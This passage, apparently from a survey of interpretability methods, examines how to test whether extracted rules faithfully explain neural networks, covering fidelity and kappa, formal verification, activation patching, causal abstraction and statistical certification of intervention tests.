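Here p₀ is the fidelity. The expected agreement pₑ is how often the rules and the network would agree if each kept its own overall proportions of answers but assigned them to patients at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Every rule set in the table has a fidelity of 95% on 1,000 patients.

| Network flags | Rules flag | Both flag | Expected agreement | Kappa | F1 |
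|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 93.2% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 90.5% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 50.0% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column gives F1, which *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) suggests for cases where one answer is rare. Here it measures how well the rules match the network's flags, not the true diagnoses. Class imbalance can also distort comparisons between extraction methods. *CORTEX* (2025) therefore gives rare classes more weight when training an ordinary decision tree for comparison.

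*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for simple rules that imitate large pretrained models for tabular data. A rule's kappa with the model must average at least 0.8 over 49 data sets, which excludes rules that match the model's accuracy but are right on different examples. In the screening case, rules that flag 50 patients would need a fidelity of about 98% to reach 0.8. The rule must also roughly reproduce the model's probabilities, come within three points of its accuracy and pass an intervention test. One rule for ten-class tasks passed the intervention test but didn't match the probabilities closely enough, so these requirements don't all measure the same thing.

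Kappa can also show whether a drop in fidelity is due only to lower chance agreement. In the NeSyFOLD experiments, fidelity fell from 93% with two kinds of room to 46% with ten. If the network predicts each kind equally often, chance agreement falls from 50% to 10%, but kappa still falls from 0.86 to 0.40, so lower chance agreement doesn't explain the decline.

### The choice of test inputs

Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested their M-of-N output rules on images altered to mislead the network. The fast gradient sign method made the alterations by shifting each pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the network's error. Of 1,000 altered digits, the most complex rules classified 376 correctly, while the network classified none correctly.

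The researchers suggest that replacing the output layer with rules may make a network more robust to some attacks. But the result also shows that the rules reproduce the output layer poorly on these images. The network classified none of them correctly and the rules classified 376 correctly, so the two disagree on at least 376. Fidelity is therefore at most 62.4%, and lower if they sometimes give different wrong answers. On ordinary digits, the rules for individual classes agreed with the network 99.6% of the time.

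The network and the rules both used the same last hidden layer, so their disagreement comes entirely from the final step. Suppose, for example, that the score for "3" is h1 + h2 + h3 and the score for "8" is h4 + h5 + h6. The rule for each digit requires at least two of its three units to exceed 1. On a normal 3, the first three units are at 2 and the others at 0, so the scores are 6 and 0. If an attack raises h4 to 7, the network answers "8", by 7 to 6. The rules still answer "3", because h4 meets only one condition however large it is. Ordinary images seldom reveal this difference between summing activations and counting those above a threshold.

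The evidence for robustness is also preliminary. The attack used the network's gradients, so it targeted the network, not the rules. Since the network got every image wrong, the researchers may have kept only successful attacks. A fair comparison would include images designed to fool the rules. Making these requires another method, because small changes to an image usually don't change a thresholded rule's answer, which leaves no gradient to follow.

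### When the rules are more accurate than the network

The same question arises with *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), which evolves rule sets from a network's answers. It starts with 100 candidate rule sets, recombines and randomly alters them over 200 generations, and favours those that agree most often with the network. The rules' conditions compare input features with thresholds or with each other. The network has two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, but the method uses only its answers.

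The researchers trained networks on three medical data sets, using only patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range. They then tested on new patients inside this range and on the excluded patients. For comparison, they evolved other rule sets directly from the true labels. All figures are accuracies on the true labels, averaged over ten runs.

| Data, training range | Network, inside | NeuroRule, inside | Network, outside | NeuroRule, outside | Rules from labels, outside |
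|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 93.8% | 90.8% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5% | 89.9% | 98.7% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
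| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 67.9% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 70.5% |

The network beats the NeuroRule rules in eight of nine cases inside the range, but the rules beat the network in seven of nine outside it. Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that the network smooths out noise in the labels and that the rules capture principles that hold more widely. Outside the range, the NeuroRule rules also beat rules learned directly from the labels in eight of nine cases, which partly supports this conclusion. But the rules learned from the labels still beat the network there in five of nine cases, so some of the advantage seems to come from the simple form of the rules.

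The paper doesn't report the rules' fidelity, which is how often they agree with the network, although the method maximises it during evolution. The first row of the table allows an estimate. Inside the range, the network made no mistakes, so the rules' fidelity is the same as their accuracy, 94.7%. Outside it, the accuracies of the rules and the network differ by 15 points, so fidelity is at most 85%.

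The rules often disagree with the network when the network is wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful. Among patients outside the range, the network misclassified 24.1% and the rules only 9.1%, so the rules fail to reproduce at least 62% of the network's mistakes on these patients. A doctor who asks why the network misdiagnosed one of them would often find that the rules give the correct diagnosis. The rules' lower error rate is a good reason to use them instead of the network, but they explain the network poorly because they don't reproduce most of its mistakes.

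In a second experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded short rule sets. For the first breast cancer case, the average number of conditions fell from 38.6 to 1.5, while accuracy inside the range, and therefore fidelity, stayed at 94.7%. Rule sets of very different complexity can match the network equally often. A doctor may prefer the short one, but its fidelity score is no evidence that it is closer to what the 48 hidden units compute.

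In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the patient data with random combinations of feature values, labelled by the network. Rules evolved on these combinations were usually less accurate on real patients. In the first breast cancer case, accuracy inside the range fell to 92.7%. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute this to the network's unreliable answers in regions with little training data. If they are right, the new rules may describe the network better across all possible inputs, even though they describe it less well on actual patients.

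### Explaining the network or explaining the data

Eshbaugh measures a similar mismatch in networks that predict numbers. The linearity score of a network f is

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where g is the linear model that comes closest to f's predictions. A score of 1 means that the linear model reproduces the network perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

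The first test used artificial data following y = x·sin(x), with some noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network explained 98% of the variance, but its linearity score was −0.01. A score near zero is expected because the curve is symmetric around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat.

In the insurance experiment described earlier, the linear imitation explained 11 points less of the variance in true costs than a linear model trained on the data. This gap is oddly large. If the researcher had fitted and scored both linear models on the same data, a linear correction to the network would raise the variance it explained by 11 points, from 87% to 98%. It seems more likely that the separate training and test data, or an imperfect fit, exaggerated the gap.

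In a third experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on that range and on the lowest and highest 10%. The linearity score, which measures the linear imitation's fidelity to the network, was about 0.65 in the middle and highest groups but only 0.29 in the lowest. The imitation made larger errors than the network in the middle group but smaller ones in the highest, even though its fidelity was about the same in both.

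Eshbaugh concludes that explaining a model's behaviour is different from explaining the structure of the data. This difference limits what people can learn about houses or diseases from rules that imitate a network. It doesn't count against using fidelity to measure imitation, since a faithful description of a bad predictor should make bad predictions.

### Proving that a rule holds

Rules with perfect fidelity on a sample can still disagree with the network on other inputs. If the rules and the network disagree on 0.3% of inputs, 1,000 random tests have a 5% chance of finding no disagreement. A verifier tries to prove that a rule holds for every input in a region, including untested ones.

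*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) combines rule extraction with such proofs. The tool fits a decision tree to the activations of one hidden layer and keeps the paths whose training examples all have the same outcome. Each path becomes a rule such as "if unit 2 is on and unit 0 is off, then class 1". To prove a rule for class c, the tool uses a verifier named Marabou to check, for every other class, whether any input in the region scores higher for that class than for c. Marabou can find such a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

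Training data alone are not enough to establish a rule. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, one rule for correctly recognised 2s held for all 917 training images it covered, but was wrong for about 5% of the new images it covered.

A "proved" rule may hold across a large region of inputs or for only one image. Gopinath and colleagues first attempt a proof over a box that encloses the training inputs covered by the rule, along with the range of their activations. If that fails, the tool narrows the activations to those of a single training example. If that fails too, it narrows the input to that example as well. This last proof always succeeds because the network is already known to give that answer for that input.

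Short output-layer rules are hard to prove without looking at the rest of the network, because whether they always hold depends on which activations the lower layers can produce together. Suppose class A leads class B by 2h1 − h2 − h3, and the rule is "if h1 > 3, then A". If h2 and h3 can both reach 4 when h1 is just above 3, B can win, since A's lead is then about 6 − 4 − 4 = −2. If the lower layers never raise h2 or h3 above 2, A leads by at least 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 whenever the rule applies.

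In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) proved a rule for images of the digit 1 without restricting the input to a box. Their network had several hidden layers of 256 units. They listed every unit that was on, or off, for at least 99% of the training images of a 1. Using the verifier Marabou, they proved that the network classifies any image with this activation pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) had the pattern.

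A looser pattern, made of the units that behaved the same way for all training images of a 1, covered 99% of the test images. But the verifier could no longer rule out most of the wrong digits, even when limited to small changes to a single image. The researchers had to accept lower coverage to get a proof, and the proof does not cover the other 16% of 1s.

Removing unnecessary conditions can increase coverage. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) dropped a pattern's conditions one at a time and restored any whose removal made the proof fail. For a breast cancer classifier with four layers of 32 units, this reduced the pattern for one diagnosis from 102 conditions to 31 and raised its coverage of the test data for that diagnosis from 81% to 95%. For the digit 0, it reduced 751 conditions to 480 and raised coverage from 72% to 99%.

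A rule with 480 conditions spread over several layers guarantees the network's answer for nearly every 0, but no one could read it as an explanation. The output-layer rules for digits need only about eight conditions, but they have exceptions and don't guarantee the answer.

The method also doesn't scale to large networks. Proving the digit 0 pattern took 751 calls to the verifier, each limited to five minutes. The researchers estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but could not verify them. Verification is NP-hard, so every known method takes very long in the worst case.

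Verifiers have improved since then, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition includes tasks with VGG16 and a vision transformer, but the report's example of a typical task concerns small changes to one image, which is much easier than covering every input with a given activation pattern. The tasks in each benchmark may take at most six hours in total.

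A proof about a network may also not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round every result. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to a decision boundary can change class because of such differences. The 2026 competition therefore counts a counterexample as fully valid only if it exactly meets every requirement when a fixed reference program runs the network. Proving properties of the rounded computation is even harder. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifiers solved less than 10% of the problems involving whole networks, a smaller share than for individual parts.

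Even a perfect proof covers only the network's answers, so proving a rule about x1 and x2 can't distinguish the exclusive-or networks A and B. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between answers external fidelity and agreement between decision processes internal fidelity, and notes that external fidelity doesn't guarantee internal fidelity. Similarly, proving that the network always outputs class 1 when a pattern of hidden units occurs doesn't show that it relies on every unit in the pattern.

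### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues divide each test of faithfulness into three parts to explain why such tests can contradict each other. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the test runs the model. The assessment rule determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule combines the results into one score, usually by averaging.

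The paper covers explanations that either select important features or give each feature a score for a single decision. Two of the tests it discusses are sufficiency, which keeps only the selected features and checks whether the model's score stays high, and comprehensiveness, which removes them and checks whether the score drops.

Suppose a model's score is 0.1, plus 0.5 if a or b is present, plus 0.3 if c is present. For an input with all three features, the score is 0.9.

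| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Score without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "c" | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The explanation "a" does better on sufficiency because a alone keeps the score higher. The explanation "c" does better on comprehensiveness because removing a changes nothing while b is present. Both tests are correct, but they check different claims, and the explanation "a" leaves it unclear whether a is enough for the answer or necessary for it.

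Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for faithfulness leaves such choices open, so they have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. Their main example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved profile and dividing the difference in risk score among the factors.

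Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

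The researchers conclude that the purpose of these notices supports comparing applicants with someone who only just qualified, because that comparison shows where the applicants fell short. They leave open how a notice should treat factors that act together. The purpose of an explanation therefore narrows the choice of tests but does not always leave only one.

The paper doesn't cover tests for rule sets, but the same three parts help compare them. For fidelity, the comparisons are the test inputs, the assessment is whether the rules and the network give the same answer, and the aggregation is an average. A proof keeps the same assessment but covers every input in a region and allows no exceptions. Both use only the model's outputs, as do all the tests that Shanklin and colleagues analyse. Choosing among such tests can make a claim about behaviour more precise, but it can't establish which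 internal steps produced that behaviour.

### When agreement is enough

Many users don't need to know how a network reaches its decisions. A regulator may want to know which loan applicants a network will refuse, and a hospital may want to predict how many patients a network will flag. Rules about the inputs serve these purposes if they agree with the network on the kinds of cases that will occur, for refusals as well as approvals.

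The full rule lists from *NN2Rules* always match the network, so an auditor can use them to determine whether changing only an applicant's sex would ever change the network's answer. Rules with 95% fidelity can't settle this, because the cases where it would may all lie in the remaining 5%.

Rules meant to describe the whole decision can't be a correct account of it if they disagree with the network on half of the inputs. Fidelity is therefore more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them.

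Relying on agreement is hardest to justify for output-layer rules. These rules save almost no effort in predicting the network's answer, because once a user has computed the values of the last hidden units, the answer takes only one more weighted sum per class. The rules are mainly useful as an explanation of how the network uses those units, and testing that explanation requires changing the units' values as well as comparing answers.

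## Testing rules by changing the network's internal values

Researchers can set a hidden unit to any value and then run the rest of the network. These interventions can distinguish between explanations that agree on every ordinary input. For example, exclusive-or network A outputs 0 when h1 is set to 0 and h2 to 1. This result confirms the network's rule "h1 and not h2" and refutes "exactly one of h1 and h2", although both rules fit the four ordinary inputs equally well.

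The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero. In network A, ablating h2 changes the answer on (1, 1) from 0 to 1 and doesn't change the other three answers. The answer on (1, 1) therefore depends on h2, but the ablation doesn't show what h2 represents.

Activation replacement, often called activation patching, inserts a value recorded during another run. A typical experiment runs a language model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then copies one component's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, scores the result as

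recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the right word scores 5 on the clean prompt, 1 on the corrupted prompt and 4 after patching, the component recovers three quarters of the difference.

An interchange intervention runs the network on one ordinary input, called the base, but gives one unit the value it has on another ordinary input, called the source. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), swapping h2 in network A produces the combination of unit values (0, 1), which no single input produces on its own. Swaps can therefore settle the choice between the two rules above.

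Collecting more ordinary inputs cannot replace changing the network's internal values. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proves this for a task built from handwritten digits. For any explanation an auditor picks from observations alone, some network fits all the observations but departs from that explanation on at least 36% of the interventions.

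### Matching interventions on the rules and the network

Causal abstraction compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler algorithm, such as a rule set. Each intermediate step of the algorithm is a variable, and a mapping links it to part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

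The rule "x1 and not x2, or x2 and not x1" agrees with network A on all four inputs. The rule has two intermediate steps, v1 = (x1 and not x2) and v2 = (x2 and not x1). A single swap shows that the network does not compute v1 at unit h1.

| Run | Rules | Network A |
|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0) | v1 = 1, v2 = 0, output 1 | h1 = 1, h2 = 0, output 1 |
| Source (1, 1) | v1 = 0 | h1 = 1 |
| Base with the source's v1 or h1 | v1 = 0, v2 = 0, output 0 | h1 = 1, h2 = 0, output 1 |

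The hypothesis predicts that the swap turns the output off, but the output stays on because h1 is "x1 or x2" and has the same value for both inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

IIA = (1/N) Σ [network(base, unit from source) = rules(base, variable from source)]

The bracket equals 1 when the outputs match. Four inputs give 16 pairs of base and source, and the false hypothesis matches network A on 10 of them, an IIA of 62.5%. This score overstates the hypothesis's accuracy because the base and source are the same in four of the pairs, so the swap changes nothing and the test only repeats the fidelity check. The hypothesis matches on six of the other 12 pairs. The correct description, with "x1 or x2" at h1, matches on all 16, as does "x1 and not x2" at unit g1 for network B.

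A variable may also correspond to several units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and outputs whether the inputs are equal in both pairs or in neither. For the first pair, it has the units max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1). When each input is 0 or 1, these are the units g1 and g2 of network B. Neither unit alone represents "x1 equals x2", but x1 equals x2 exactly when the two units have the same value.

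A causal claim must therefore include its mapping from variables to parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

### Two simple rules for tabular foundation models

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* combines interventions with the measures of agreement described earlier. A tabular foundation model receives a whole table with labels on only some rows and fills in the missing labels without training on that table. The study covers three models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, on 49 classification data sets. Their average accuracies are between 85.4% and 86.4%, so accuracy can't show whether they work the same way.

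The study sets four criteria for calling a simple rule a faithful surrogate for a model. Three measure agreement between the rule and the model: a correlation of at least 0.85 between their class probabilities, an accuracy gap of at most three points, and a kappa of at least 0.8. The fourth is the intervention test, in which the rule must still match the model after a change that preserves only the components named in the rule.

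In layer 9 of TabPFNv2's 12 layers, each unlabelled row divides its attention among the labelled rows. The rule for this model adds up the attention given to each class and uses the total as that class's probability. For example, if a patient's row gives 0.7 and 0.1 of its attention to two ill patients and 0.2 to a healthy one, the rule gives an 80% probability of illness. The correlation between the rule's probabilities and the model's own is 0.89 on average across the data sets. It is 0.93 for two classes and 0.80 for ten.

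To test the rule, the researchers made layer 9 attend equally to every labelled row. Accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, the same as always choosing the most common class. No single attention head accounted for the drop. When they zeroed the layer's six heads one at a time on ten data sets, zeroing the most important head lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, although the largest single drop was 17.3 points.

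TabPFNv2 clearly needs selective attention in layer 9, but this doesn't establish that it counts votes, since later layers could use the attended rows in some other way. Testing the fourth criterion would require making attention uniform everywhere except in layer 9 and checking whether the vote still matches, an experiment the researchers suggest. But their summary of the criteria cites the collapse after flattening attention in layer 9 as the evidence. They acknowledge that this collapse shows only that selective attention in layer 9 is necessary, and that later layers may contribute when there are many classes.

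TabICLv2 suits a different rule, which averages the final representations of the labelled rows in each class to form a prototype, then assigns a new row to the class with the nearest prototype. This is the nearest-class-mean decision that appears in neural collapse. The rule is 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the model, and matches the model's answer on 92.2% of rows. It reproduces the model's confidence much less well. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy is 0.46 for the rule and 0.04 for the model.

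The paper reports that the vote meets the joint criterion on 40 of the 49 data sets and the prototype rule on 43. According to an appendix, these counts are based on only the first two criteria, probabilities and accuracy. On average, however, the vote is 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFNv2. According to the paper, a similar vote for Mitra falls short of the standard because its gap is 4.5 points, so the TabPFNv2 vote also falls short by that standard.

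#### Transplanting the rules

The researchers also applied each rule to the other models' representations. The table shows average accuracy, including that of a newly trained linear classifier.

| Model | Its own output | Vote | Prototypes | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 52.3% | 61.7% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 76.9% | 77.6% |

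The large losses are evidence against one worry about output-layer rules, that any sensible classifier would succeed on any network's final representation. Prototypes work on TabICLv2 because its final layer groups rows by class, and they fail on TabPFNv2. But the transplants don't show which method TabICLv2 uses, because a linear classifier and a vote among the five nearest labelled rows (85.6%) both do as well as the prototypes.

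For the prototype rule, the summary's evidence under the fourth criterion is that transplanted rules fail. A transplant compares how well a rule fits different networks. It doesn't involve changing a value inside TabICLv2 and observing the model's answer.

TabICLv2's design suggests that the rule would fail such a test. The model computes each prediction from the final representation of the unlabelled row alone. Swapping the final representations of the labelled rows between two classes would therefore swap the prototypes and reverse the rule's answers, but leave the model's answers unchanged. Although the rule predicts the model's answers well, it is wrong about this step of the computation.

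The researchers also used the rules to design attacks on the input table. Flipping the labels of the most central rows should mislead a vote, and replacing numbers with their ranks should distort distances to prototypes. On 24 data sets, flipping labels lowered TabPFNv2's performance by 3.7 points and TabICLv2's by 3.3. Replacing numbers with ranks lowered them by 8.0 and 10.1 points, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Both attacks worked, but their effects on the two models were so similar that they barely help to distinguish a vote from a prototype rule.

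The paper says that its rules "are not claims about internal computation" and calls them falsifiable descriptions of behaviour. Its abstract makes the stronger claim that causal interventions confirmed each mechanism. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better, especially for TabICLv2. The prototype rule explains the output layer successfully, but its success depends mostly on the layers below. A nearest-neighbour classifier already reaches 82.4% after the first of the 12 blocks that process whole rows.

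### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

Researchers who test for causal abstraction in trained networks rarely expect a variable in the algorithm to correspond to a single unit. They first use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to describe a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate between the base and the source, and use the inverse function to convert the result back to ordinary activations. If the map is a rotation, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the units' activations. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's after swaps.

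Training the map raises a problem that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, turned into a theorem. If the map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always have different activations.
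3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof uses the map as an unlimited lookup table. Because every input has its own activations, the map can store the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and the remaining information in the spare ones. A swap then creates a new combination of coordinates, which the inverse map can send to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. Such activations exist by the third assumption. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's steps, and the network only provides a distinct label for each input.

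The second assumption fails for network A, so the refutation above holds for any choice of map. Network A gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same representation, so with base (0, 0), a swap from either source must give the same output. But the hypothesis about v1 requires an output of 0 for the first source and 1 for the second. Complete neural collapse would have a similar effect in a trained network, because no map could recover differences between images of the same class. Real collapse is incomplete, and a powerful enough map can use the small differences that remain.

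Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. They trained a small network to take two pairs of vectors and decide whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the algorithm that checks each pair separately matched the first layers much better than the third, as earlier researchers had found. With non-linear maps, the same algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80%.

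They found the same with language models on sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a map, and Bob gave it to", which should continue with "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm to Pythia models of every size tested, even when the models had random weights. The largest of these models began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every step before and after. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

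These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model doesn't, so a high IIA cannot be evidence that it has learned the algorithm. Testing the learned maps on sentences with names not used in training is a partial remedy. The maps failed on these sentences, whereas a map that had found a real variable for word order should have worked.

### Replies to the triviality objection

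The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier form of this objection. They argued that computation becomes trivial if a physical system counts as running a program whenever some mapping links the system's states to the program's. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations. The theorem shows that even this requirement isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted.

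Geiger and colleagues accept this result and keep the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm. Even with a contrived mapping, a researcher can predict which internal changes will produce which outputs. But they deny that every implemented algorithm explains the system well, because a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and does so by comparing each pair, the child should be able to do the same with arrows once they can tell up from down.

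One of their examples shows how a mapping can make a variable with no effect appear to have one. A circuit has two intermediate variables. D1 records whether the first two inputs are equal, and D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, so D1 has no effect on it. The mapping defines B1 as D1, and B2 as "D1 and D2 have the same value". B2 is true exactly when the last two inputs are equal, so the circuit seems to compare each pair and then compare the results. But changing B1 while keeping B2 fixed also requires changing D2, which changes the output.

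The demand for prediction is sensible, as the failure on new names shows, but it doesn't determine which mappings to allow. The philosophers expect the answer to differ between kinds of system. They also point out that some of the contrived mappings were very hard to learn. For one algorithm, which copies the first input before using it, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, but for others a nearly perfect map was easy to learn.

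The usual compromise is to restrict the maps to rotations or other linear functions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't safe either. It describes a hypothetical language model with an extra unit that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

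Suppose the gender unit is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the value along the verb direction is −1 for both, which gives "is". A rotation can create a coordinate that is half gender and half verb. Copying this coordinate's value from "the woman" into "the man" raises gender from −2 to 0 and the verb value from −1 to 1, which gives "are". This makes gender appear to control the verb, although the gender unit affects nothing.

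A fidelity check would expose this illusion, since the unaltered model still writes "is" after "the woman", but it would miss the circuit with D1 and D2, which gives the right answer on every input. The researchers also found such parasitic features in real language models, in grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, when they allowed only slightly more freedom than a rotation does. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

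Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, agree and avoid matching a network to a proposed algorithm. They test whether two networks share an algorithm by generating variants of each and comparing the representations. They tried this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once. On average, networks that sort the list were much more similar to one another (0.43 on a scale up to 1) than to networks that look for duplicates (0.01), although all were at least 96% accurate. The method can separate networks that reach the same answers in different ways, as A and B do, but it gives only a similarity score, not a description of either computation.

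The objection applies less to rules about individual units than to most algorithms. The predicate "unit 54 is above its threshold" fixes the mapping before the test starts, so nobody can train a map to make the rule succeed. This no longer holds when a researcher replaces the unit with a concept and searches the layer for a direction that fits.

### Statistical guarantees for intervention tests

An IIA score is an estimate from a sample of swaps, and its value depends on which swaps the researcher tries. To address both issues, Asiaee requires the evaluator to state which inputs and interventions the claim covers and to give each test a score between 0 and 1. Certified interventional fidelity then puts a confidence interval around the average score over all of those inputs and interventions.

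If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a standard bound gives the half-width of the interval:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. With 5,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the true score is within 1.9 points of the measured one. This guarantee fails if the evaluator keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. A confidence sequence remains valid no matter how often the evaluator checks, but its interval is wider, at 4.6 points in the same example. A second type of confidence sequence gives a narrower interval when the scores vary little, and it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

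Evaluators may also test suspected failures more often, provided they weight the results to compensate. If one kind of swap makes up 1% of the declared population but 10% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of 0.1.

One experiment is directly relevant to explanations that use only part of the last hidden layer. Asiaee trained a digit classifier with 512 units in that layer and made reduced versions that kept 256. Each test swapped each retained unit's value between two images with probability p, in both the full and the reduced network, and compared the two networks' answers.

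| Reduced version | Agreement, p = 0.1 | Agreement, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merges units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeps random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With p = 0.1, it took 64 tests to certify that the best version agrees with the full network on at least 90% of swaps. With p = 0.5, no version qualified. One likely reason is that the full network's other 256 units keep their original values and pull the answer back towards the first image. A claim that the reduced network "preserves the computation" is therefore incomplete without the value of p.

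A certificate can support a false explanation. The hypothesis about v1 in network A is right on every test where the base and source inputs are the same, and on half of the others. If the two inputs differ in only 10% of the tests, its true score is 90% + 5% = 95%, and with enough tests the method would certify a score above 90%. Asiaee says that the method solves an estimation problem. It doesn't establish that the chosen score measures the relevant causal structure.

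### What an output-layer rule can be tested on

Output-layer rules suit these tests well because their conditions depend on units whose values a researcher can set. In the earlier example, the score for "3" is h1 + h2 + h3, the score for "8" is h4 + h5 + h6, and the rule for each digit requires two of its three units to exceed 1. A typical 3 has the activations (2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0), and a typical 8 has (0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2). The rules have perfect fidelity on both.

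When the 3 is the base and the 8 is the source, the rules match the network on all six ways to swap one unit. They match it on only nine of the 15 ways to swap two units, or 60%. If both units come from the first three, the activations become, for example, (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0). The network still outputs "3", by 2 to 0, but neither rule applies. If both come from the last three, the network also outputs "3", by 6 to 4, but both rules apply.

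These tests can check each part of a rule. Replacing one activation above the threshold with another above it should not change the network's output, which tests whether binarisation discards anything that matters. Replacing the activations of units that the rule doesn't mention should not change the output either. For the rule that identified person 32 from five units, a researcher could keep those five activations and replace the other 251 with activations from photographs of someone else. If the network then classified the input as another person, the rule would have left out units that affect the output, despite its 100% fidelity.

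Swaps can create activations that no image produces, so a rule that fails only on those may still describe how the network handles real images. Hybrids such as NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT automatically pass every test on their rules' conditions, because the rules are the last step of the model.

Swapping values in the last hidden layer can't test an explanation of how its units get those values. For example, the rule "h1 and not h2" gets the same results on all these tests for network A and for the variant described earlier, whose second unit is on whenever x2 is on. Swaps in earlier layers don't help, because the rule only maps h1 and h2 to a class and doesn't predict how those swaps change h1 and h2.

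Testing the lower layers therefore requires a further claim about them. One such claim is a unit's name, such as "bathtub", which a researcher could test by removing the bathtub from a photograph and seeing whether the unit turns off. CRISP's clauses about pixels are another, and Chan and colleagues tested them by feeding the predicted unit states into the network's own output layer. But that test only checks whether the clauses supply usable values. Testing whether the network computes those values in the same way would require writing rules for the layers in between and intervening on those layers too.
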